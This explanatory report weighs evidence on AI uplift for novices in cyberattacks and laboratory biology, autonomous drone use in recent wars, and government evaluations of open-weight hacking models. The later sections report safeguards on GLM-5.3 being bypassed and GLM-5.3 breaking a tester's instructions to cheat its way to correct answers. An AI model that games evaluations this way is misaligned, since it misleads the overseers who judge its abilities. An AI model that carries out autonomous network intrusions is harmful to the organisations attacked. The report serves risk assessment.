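In the best trial of AI-assisted hacking, AI helped beginners less than one would expect. Hacking needs little besides knowledge and software, so one would expect AI to help beginners most there. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from the research organisation RAND, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people three practice attacks to carry out from beginning to end. Half could use closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

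In most comparisons, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people finished. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills, or perhaps the motivation, to carry on. This resembles the invented example in which only the first step improves, so many more people get started but most still fail at a later step.

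Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of that half needed three or more further messages. An open model without refusals would not cause this delay, so the trial may understate what an equally capable one could do.

It is also unclear who gains most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did better with AI and less-skilled teams did worse, roughly the reverse of RAND's pattern. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Agents are also harder to supervise than chatbots.

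*Beyond Automation*, a 2026 study, looked at penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems. Testers with AI performed better on average, but they also strayed much more often onto systems they had no permission to test. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but activity in the wrong place can alert a defender, so the same tool might help an intruder break in while making them easier to detect.

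RAND's trial was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) gave the same challenges to an agent running on newer closed models, and it solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. The main skill a beginner still needed for these exercises was installing the agent. But no defenders were watching the practice systems, so neither study measured the ability to avoid detection.

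### At a desk and at a laboratory bench

The best evidence on whether AI can teach practical skill comes from biology, although a virus is not an autonomous system. In summer 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory. The participants used harmless materials to practise tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading closed models with the developers' safety filters switched off.

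Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, so they had badly underestimated how hard the work was for both groups.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Small gains at many steps can add up, as in the ten-step example, but here they did not increase the number who finished. Participants in both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model,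 perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching.

The result was very different for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on hard biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability.

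The two trials used different people and tasks, and accuracy on written problems doesn't measure the chance of completing a laboratory step. Still, if lack of knowledge had been beginners' main obstacle, a gain of that size would probably have appeared in the laboratory trial too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two results and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, so the 2025 laboratory result may not hold for newer models.

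Earlier trials were mostly too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks since 2023. One laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten favoured AI but was too small to be reliable. A further study found 2.53-fold uplift with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with its Claude Sonnet 4. An uplift figure therefore applies to a particular model and task, not to "AI" in general.

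Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That uncertainty can be a good reason for caution before a release, since a mistake could be very harmful, but it doesn't show that the models provide such help.

### From closed models to open ones

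Nearly all the people in these trials used closed models, most of them from 2025. The trials are therefore out of date as evidence about the best closed models of late 2026, but they may be a better guide to open models. The strongest open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on common tests, so someone who downloads one in late 2026 should get a model roughly as capable as those the participants used in mid-2025, or better. The participants in the laboratory trial also worked without safety filters, as the user of a downloaded model can.

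This inference depends on the capability lag being similar for biology, hacking and robotics, which common tests don't establish. It also applies only to the largest open models. Open models that run on an ordinary laptop are the easiest to use in private, but they failed most of their drone missions. A builder who wants a stronger model has to buy better hardware or rent a server, and renting is less private.

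None of these trials measured whether beginners could obtain restricted materials or avoid attention, and none asked anyone to build a weapon. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out buying supplies and setting up a laboratory, and they didn't require participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. Those omissions limit any estimate of P. A project can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest step, whether or not the steps are independent. For an armed drone or a biological weapon, that step may well be one that nobody has tested.

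## Who uses autonomous weapons made from civilian technology?

Evidence about actual weapons has to come from wars, arrests and statements by people who make or fight with drones. It is weaker than evidence from a trial, partly because officials, manufacturers and journalists use the word "autonomous" loosely. The "already here" claim depends on whether a person or software picks the target.

In remote piloting, a person watches the drone's camera feed, picks the target and steers the drone into it. With last-stretch guidance, the person still picks the target, but software flies the final part of the approach. With target selection, the person chooses at most an area and a kind of target, and software selects which object or person to hit. The record of drones selecting their own targets is short and disputed.

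### Libya: one paragraph in a UN report

The claim that robots have already hunted people comes largely from a 548-page report that a UN Panel of Experts issued in March 2021. One paragraph describes an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, when forces of Libya's UN-backed government routed troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops and their convoys. It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone designed to dive at a target and explode. It looks much like a consumer drone, but the Turkish company STM builds it as a military product.

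Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints the UN panel's passage beside an article by James Vincent of The Verge, who read it more carefully than the headline writers did. The panel wrote "or", so a reader can't tell which weapons hit whom. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one that day. As Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes, the panel did not say for certain that such a weapon had killed anyone without human supervision. Vincent took "significant casualties" to mean casualties among Haftar's troops, but the wording of the UN text suggests the panel meant losses of their anti-aircraft missile systems.

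The panel also had to rely mainly on testimony and social media because war and the pandemic kept its members from visiting, according to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. The French article suggests that nobody could tell that the drones were flying without an operator unless they had equipment to intercept the radio signals.

STM denied that its drones had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but had steered themselves only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike (*Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots*, 2021). The sources were anonymous and had an obvious interest in saying this. However, STM had itself advertised machine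 learning that could respond to vehicles and people, though a manufacturer has an interest in exaggerating that ability.

Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel had heavily implied that the Kargu-2 was used autonomously. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought only that it could work that way, and that nobody necessarily knew if it had. Kallenborn also said that a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously looks exactly like one with a pilot, which is a problem in nearly every later case too.

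Libya is therefore a possible but unconfirmed first use, and it might not have been the first even if confirmed. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives at any radar it detects, and a land mine is also an autonomous weapon under a loose enough definition. The Lieber Institute's article explains that the Kargu-2 differs because STM designed it to classify objects in a camera image and to attack people. A child in the street doesn't carry a radar, as Kallenborn remarked, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

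### Ukraine and Russia: pilots with more and more help

People have flown most of the drones in Ukraine. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports the defence ministry's count of 819,737 successful strikes by Ukrainian drones in 2025, all confirmed by video. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) cites the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who said drones accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes by September 2026. Both figures come from one side of the war, and a video of a hit doesn't show how much of the steering a pilot did. Still, nobody disputes that piloted drones are in routine use.

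Jamming is the main reason for adding AI to drones. A jammer cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, but software can track a target the pilot has marked and steer the drone to it without the link. Ukrainian troops use such software for the last few hundred metres, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence later reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from very few strikes to a modest number. The ministry also described a test in which drones from seven companies had to find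 and hit a moving vehicle while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Drones from six companies passed, succeeding in at least two of three attempts, and the ministry recommended them for purchase. It insisted that a human still makes the decision to strike.

The best evidence of scale is about the Hornet, an American loitering munition, which is a drone that can wait in the air before it dives at a target. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine launched over 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both statements come from one unnamed defence source. According to the reference work that Rozouvan cites, the Hornet can detect and engage targets by itself, but this doesn't establish how often it chose its own targets.

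A Russian security source, however, told the state news agency Tass that most of Ukraine's long-range drones fly pre-programmed routes, while operators actively control some of those sent against valuable targets. A drone on a pre-programmed route is autonomous only in the way the farmer's route-following drone was. The Hornet is a poor example of weaponized civilian technology because a company founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, designed it for war.

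Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. It concludes that no weapon yet combines navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. Yet one interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus", said that both Ukraine and Russia already have this capability and don't use it widely. The two statements conflict if "exist" means that such a weapon has been built, but not if it means that soldiers can rely on one.

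Reliability seems to be the main obstacle. A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks for training. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, said the image matching is one piece among some 35 others that need to work. Two armies with strong incentives, thousands of engineers and a front line to test on have found integration hard, though it may well be all that remains, as Choussat argued.

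By autumn 2026, fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years, according to McAuliffe (2026) in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*. A month later, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027.

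### When the machine may have chosen

A few cases from the war go further than last-stretch guidance, although the evidence for each has gaps.

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test from about two years earlier near the town of Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked with no human input. Kokhanovskyy was not there. According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, an army unit ran the test and then sent piloted drones to check the results, which he described as "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

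Nobody has independently confirmed Kokhanovskyy's account. The drones sent back no video, so later flights could show dead soldiers and a wrecked truck but not how the drones had picked them. As a developer, he gains from advertising what his products can do, but he was also describing something Ukraine officially forbids. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* points out that the country bans drones from autonomously targeting people in the final stage of an attack. He also said that nobody had used the method more widely. If his account is true, the ten drones achieved modest results, which might explain the limited use.

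Bondar (2026), in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judges that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts who examined the wreckage of intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run AI software but no equipment that would let an operator control the drone. Observers had also seen V2Us pick targets on their own and fly in coordinated groups.

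A missing radio is better evidence of autonomy than anything from Libya, because nobody can pilot a drone that has no link. It doesn't prove target selection, since the drone could simply fly to a preprogrammed point. The evidence for target selection depends on what observers saw in flight. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators can take manual control, which conflicts with the account of a missing radio. Russia may have built more than one version. Either way, most of the information comes from Ukraine's military intelligence service, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), which dates the first known combat use to February 2025, adds "if these reports are true".

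The most detailed case is from Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, where a Russian drone killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, summarises The New York Times's findings, which drew on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. Operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station. Near the end of the flight, software trained to recognise propane tanks reportedly selected the target on its own. The drone then failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of the station.

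A person chose the place and the kind of object to attack, leaving the drone to select the specific object. The drone's choice was narrow, but it meets the definition of target selection. The deaths resulted from a steering failure, so better target recognition would not have prevented them. The Insider calls them the first documented civilian deaths from such a drone. In April, Bondar had already written about civilian casualties from the V2U, so "first" may depend on what counts as documented.

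Together, these cases make it likely that at least one state has used a drone that selected its own target, but they don't show that any army uses such drones routinely.

### A free autopilot over Russian airfields

In June 2025, in an operation known as Spiderweb, Ukrainian forces hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at military airfields. The news site 404 Media reported that the drones ran ArduPilot, a free and open civilian autopilot, even though its stated purpose is peaceful.

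Two of ArduPilot's founders, Chris Anderson and Jason Short, publicly expressed astonishment. Short wrote that he had only wanted to make flying robots. The project's code of conduct commits its developers not to knowingly help anyone turn the software into a weapon. It does not bind users, because the licence allows any use and, as with open-weight models, nobody can recall the copies.

An autopilot can't tell a bomber from a fuel truck, so something else had to recognize the targets. Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost their signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By this account, pilots flew the drones remotely unless the link failed. It is unclear how many drones needed the AI, and only Ukraine is in a position to know. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told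 Euromaidan Press that the Russians afterwards used paint and tyres to change the look of their aircraft and confuse image recognition. They evidently took the possibility of AI targeting seriously, though this doesn't show how much the drones relied on it in the attack.

Spiderweb shows that free software is good enough for a sophisticated attack, and it shows this more convincingly than a laboratory demonstration would. It is weaker evidence that free software made the attack possible. ArduPilot saved the planners work, but Ukraine's large drone industry could probably have written or bought another autopilot. Most would-be attackers would find it much harder to smuggle the drones across a hostile country than to get an autopilot.

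### Armed groups and cartels

Non-state actors have used drones for more than twenty years, but there is no confirmed case of a non-state actor killing someone with a drone that chose its own target.

Armed groups' early drone programmes depended on states. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, traces them to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, which flew Iranian-made surveillance drones over Israel as early as 2004. Hamas later built its own programme with Iranian support and by copying Israeli drones that had crashed or been shot down. The Houthis in Yemen, also with Iranian help, developed drones that have hit targets in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. These are the most capable drones in non-state hands, and open tools don't explain how the groups got them.

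Islamic State is the better example for the argument about cheap technology. It used shop-bought drones to scout a Syrian air base before capturing it in 2014, and later to direct artillery and suicide vehicles. In 2016 and 2017, during the fighting over Mosul in Iraq and Raqqa in Syria, its fighters also used drones to drop grenades and other small explosives. Paterson and Khalil judge that these attacks took very little technical expertise and had a disproportionately large effect. The drones also recorded dramatic aerial footage, which the group used for recruitment.

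The evidence for these attacks is good, because Islamic State published footage of them and the troops under attack confirmed them. The footage also indicates that the drones were not autonomous. A fighter hovered the drone over a target, watched the video and released the explosive, so a person made every decision. Image-recognition models were free to download by then, but the group had little need for them.

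Other armed groups have since used piloted drones. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, some to disable surveillance equipment along the border. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024, had its own drone unit and workshops with 3D printers. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has dropped explosives from commercial drones since about 2023. Islamic State's West African branch began attacking Nigerian army bases with drones in late 2024. Information about the African cases comes mostly from army statements and the groups' own videos, so the number of attacks is uncertain, but the reports describe ordinary drones flown by people.

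Mexican cartels began adapting commercial drones in the early 2010s to carry drugs and watch the police, according to *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026), an article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. They now routinely use armed drones against rivals, police and civilians. Criminal groups elsewhere in Latin America use them too, and governments across the region are struggling to keep up, according to Amaya (2026) in *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America*.

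GNET also cites growing evidence that cartel members have sought combat experience in Ukraine to learn its drone tactics. If so, the cartels are training pilots. The war's best-known drones are first-person-view models, which a pilot flies through the drone's own camera, and flying one well takes practice. A cartel that could get a reliable target-selecting drone would have less reason to send anyone to a war. Drone tactics are spreading quickly, but so far the cartels seem to be learning mostly how to fly the drones themselves.

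### Domestic extremists

Outside war zones, most recorded cases are arrests. Paterson and Khalil write that the number of violent plots involving drones "has increased sharply over the past five years". They give no total or yearly figures, so the size of the increase is hard to judge, though the individual cases they describe allow a rough check.

The brief names five plots by domestic extremists involving armed drones from 2021 to 2025. British police arrested a doctoral student in 2023 for building drones for Islamic State with a 3D printer. In 2024 the US authorities stopped a teenager who planned to attack a Pride parade in Phoenix and a man who planned to destroy a power station in Nashville. In October 2025 Belgian police foiled a plot against elected officials, and a month later an Australian operation led to seven arrests and the discovery of a drone carrying an explosive. The brief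 names only two comparable plots in the preceding ten years, one against the Pentagon and US Capitol in 2011 and one against a Pennsylvania power station in 2020.

Two cases in the earlier period and five in the later one, which is half as long, are consistent with a sharp rise. But Paterson and Khalil chose these cases as illustrations, and their list leaves out plots that never became public. Police forces have also been looking harder for drones, which would produce more arrests even if the number of plotters stayed the same.

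None of the five plots killed anyone, and nothing in the descriptions suggests that the drones would have chosen their own targets. More experienced people were behind the attacks that did cause explosions. Defectors from Venezuela's military were linked to a failed drone attack on President Nicolás Maduro in 2018, and Iraqi insurgents hit the prime minister's home in 2021 without killing him. Some extremists have used drones only for surveillance. The gunman who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had surveyed his targets with a drone.

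Paterson and Khalil are less clear about AI. Their key findings list AI-assisted navigation among the things that make it easier to turn drones into weapons. Later they write that developing autonomous navigation requires "advanced coding capability, testing infrastructure, and specialist knowledge", and treat 3D printing as the easier route for an amateur. Both could be true, since using a finished feature takes much less skill than developing one. The experiments with AI-written drone software also suggest that development now requires less coding skill, though not necessarily less testing. The brief contains no case of an extremist who had used or developed such navigation for a weapon.

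Paterson and Khalil warn against treating these failures as the limit of what extremists can do. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, reports a similar view from analysts who think that the jihadi movement is too fractured to repeat the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that advanced technologies pose an equally dangerous threat. This forecast may prove right, but the cases so far support it only for drones that people fly.

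### How long did adoption take?

Consumer drones are one of the few cases where it is possible to measure how long non-state groups took to turn a civilian technology into a weapon. Parrot began selling its phone-controlled drone in 2010. In October 2016, according to The New York Times, an explosive hidden in a small Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq who had taken the drone away to examine it. This is the earliest well-documented killing by a non-state group using a consumer-type drone, and it came about six years after Parrot's drone went on sale.

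The estimate depends on the starting point, and Parrot's first model was close to a toy. The delay is a little under four years if counted from January 2013, when the Chinese company DJI launched the first of its popular Phantom drones, and decades if counted from hobbyists' radio-controlled aircraft. The idea of using such aircraft as weapons is old. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had looked into a remote-controlled helicopter for spreading chemical and biological weapons. All these delays would be shorter if an earlier drone killing went unrecorded.

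Four to six years is therefore a reasonable estimate for a well-funded group that held territory and was fighting a war, but it doesn't apply to every group. GNET dates the cartels' use of armed drones to roughly the past four years, about a decade after they started smuggling with drones. None of the domestic extremist cases that Paterson and Khalil describe had led to a death from a drone attack by the end of 2025, fifteen years after Parrot's launch. All these groups could buy much the same product, so availability can't explain the difference.

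No non-state group has yet been confirmed to have used a weapon that selects its own targets, so nobody can calculate the delay between the technology's civilian release and its first such use. DJI was selling a drone that could recognise and follow a person by 2016. Following someone the user has picked is only part of what a target-selecting weapon does, but if that is the starting point, the delay is already at least ten years. Such use could still come, because the software available in 2026 is far better than it was in 2016. A long wait for the first use also wouldn't mean that other groups would be slow to copy it. Islamic State went from its first known drone killing to frequent drone attacks within months.

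The first use may also have already happened without anyone noticing. Kallenborn's remark about the Kargu-2 applies even more strongly here, because police who recover the remains of a drone may have no reason to check what its software was doing. This is more of a concern for a single killing than for a large attack, which would be investigated thoroughly.

### Where drones stand on the five stages

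"Already here" has a different answer for each arrangement and each kind of user.

| | States | Armed groups and cartels | Domestic extremists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Stage five, regular use | Stage five, regular use | Stage three for armed drones, with several failed plots |
| Last-stretch guidance | Stage five in Ukraine | Stage two, no confirmed use | Stage two, no confirmed use |
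| Target selection | Probably stage four, used at least once | Stage two, no confirmed use | Stage two, no confirmed use |

The entries for remote piloting are the most certain, though stage three is a generous rating for extremists, since they needed explosives as well as a drone and most were caught. Last-stretch guidance in Ukraine is at stage five because the defence ministry and Rozouvan's source both say it is common, but neither gives figures that outsiders can check. The "probably" for target selection is based more on the V2U and Zaporizhzhia than on Libya or Chasiv Yar.

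For non-state actors, the evidence for stage two comes from other people's demonstrations. Stage three is hard to justify for them because the working systems belong to armies and their suppliers. Wenus's people-chasing drone comes closest to a counterexample, but it was unarmed and took an experienced engineer to build.

An armed group could skip stage three, however. Hezbollah and the Houthis got long-range drones before amateurs could build them, because Iran supplied the drones or the expertise. An armed group could get a target-selecting drone in the same way, or capture or buy one as the war in Ukraine produces more of them. In that case, hobbyists' skill and the availability of open models would have had little to do with the first non-state use.

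## What can downloadable models do in a cyberattack?

Unlike a drone, a hacking agent is entirely software, so a person who downloads a capable model already has most of it. If open tools have made any dangerous application widely available, it is probably this one.

### How testers measure hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. AISI tested the models on short tasks and simulated networks.

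A short task tests a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. It uses a set of 70 to compare models over time. Of these, 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 require an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task, and its score is the average success rate.

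A model can do well on such tasks and still be unable to carry out a whole attack. To test whole attacks, AISI's experts build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. An agent starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete the attack without help. One range, "The Last Ones," imitates a company network of about 20 computers. Its attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An agent's score is the number of steps it completes before using 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

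This range differed from a well-defended network in ways that helped the attacker. Nobody was monitoring it, it had no defensive software, the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the builders had made sure that the attack could be completed. However, AISI did not tune its set-up to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated what they can do.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

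The strongest open model in AISI's July study was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February, at all four levels of difficulty. On the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's ability, at four to seven months. Its internal tests through most of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

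AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The second open model in the study, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never a leading model for hacking.

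The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. One of the tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In this test, a model is given 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and tries to build an exploit, or working attack, from each. More powerful exploits score more points. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the points. The closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 38.1% and 40.7%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected defenders, scored 57.2%.

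Other testers were more impressed. Graphistry and Semgrep, two companies, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These results don't necessarily conflict with CAISI's, since finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are different tasks.

Developers' own claims need more caution. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. But GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that developers couldn't train models on it.

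Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. It scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24% this time, a few points more than CAISI had reported two weeks earlier, so small differences on such tests probably mean little. A large gap remained for the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20.

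On "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The two agencies concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

The multiplied-steps model helps explain why an AI model can go from stalling to finishing so quickly. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent that finishes one time in ten would need about a 93% chance of success at each step. Finishing seven times in ten, as the best closed model did, would take about 99%. On a long attack, a gain of six percentage points per step can therefore turn a rare success into the usual result. Real steps are not equally hard, however, and agents tend to get stuck at particular ones.

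### GLM-5.3, judged by a competitor and others

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find security flaws. It announced the model in August and held back the weights for two weeks because of what the model could do. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

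At the end of September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, an ability that Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models' results as close. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

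Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if people think an open rival is dangerous. The comparison of safeguards also matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through someone else's service, since those who download the model can remove them.

The finding about ability is more important, and testers who sell no rival model broadly support it. Fasano and colleagues quote a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, though CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to stay ahead of China's. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

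The security research firm Irregular tested longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the previous model solved none of the multi-stage challenges. It often got through an early stage but no further. The improvement is real, although "at least once" is a generous standard because a single lucky run counts as much as a reliable success.

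Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 also broke Irregular's instructions in separate tests and reached some correct answers by cheating. A score that includes such answers can overstate the model's skill, because a shortcut that exists in a test may not exist in a real network.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with June's frontier

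In spring 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever measured. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open models would repeat those advances. Five months later, an open model had come close to repeating them. Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI takes to represent the closed frontier of June 2026.

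The new ranges were better protected than "The Last Ones". On the first, called Doing Life, every machine ran antivirus software and the builders had disabled weaker login methods (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Many small companies have little more protection than this, but it is far weaker than having a security team that notices intruders and responds.

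Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model completed the hardest range. These are too few attempts to rank the two models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

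Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports AISI's figure of about $42 for each successful attack. An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. If those cost about as much as successful ones, a model that succeeds three times in ten costs roughly $140 per success. That is still very cheap for a break-in that might have taken a skilled person days.

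The testers had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards to measure its full ability, but they ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and it did not refuse any requests. The two models look equal on the range but differ in practice, because anyone can use Kimi as it was tested, while ordinary customers cannot use Mythos 5 without its safeguards.

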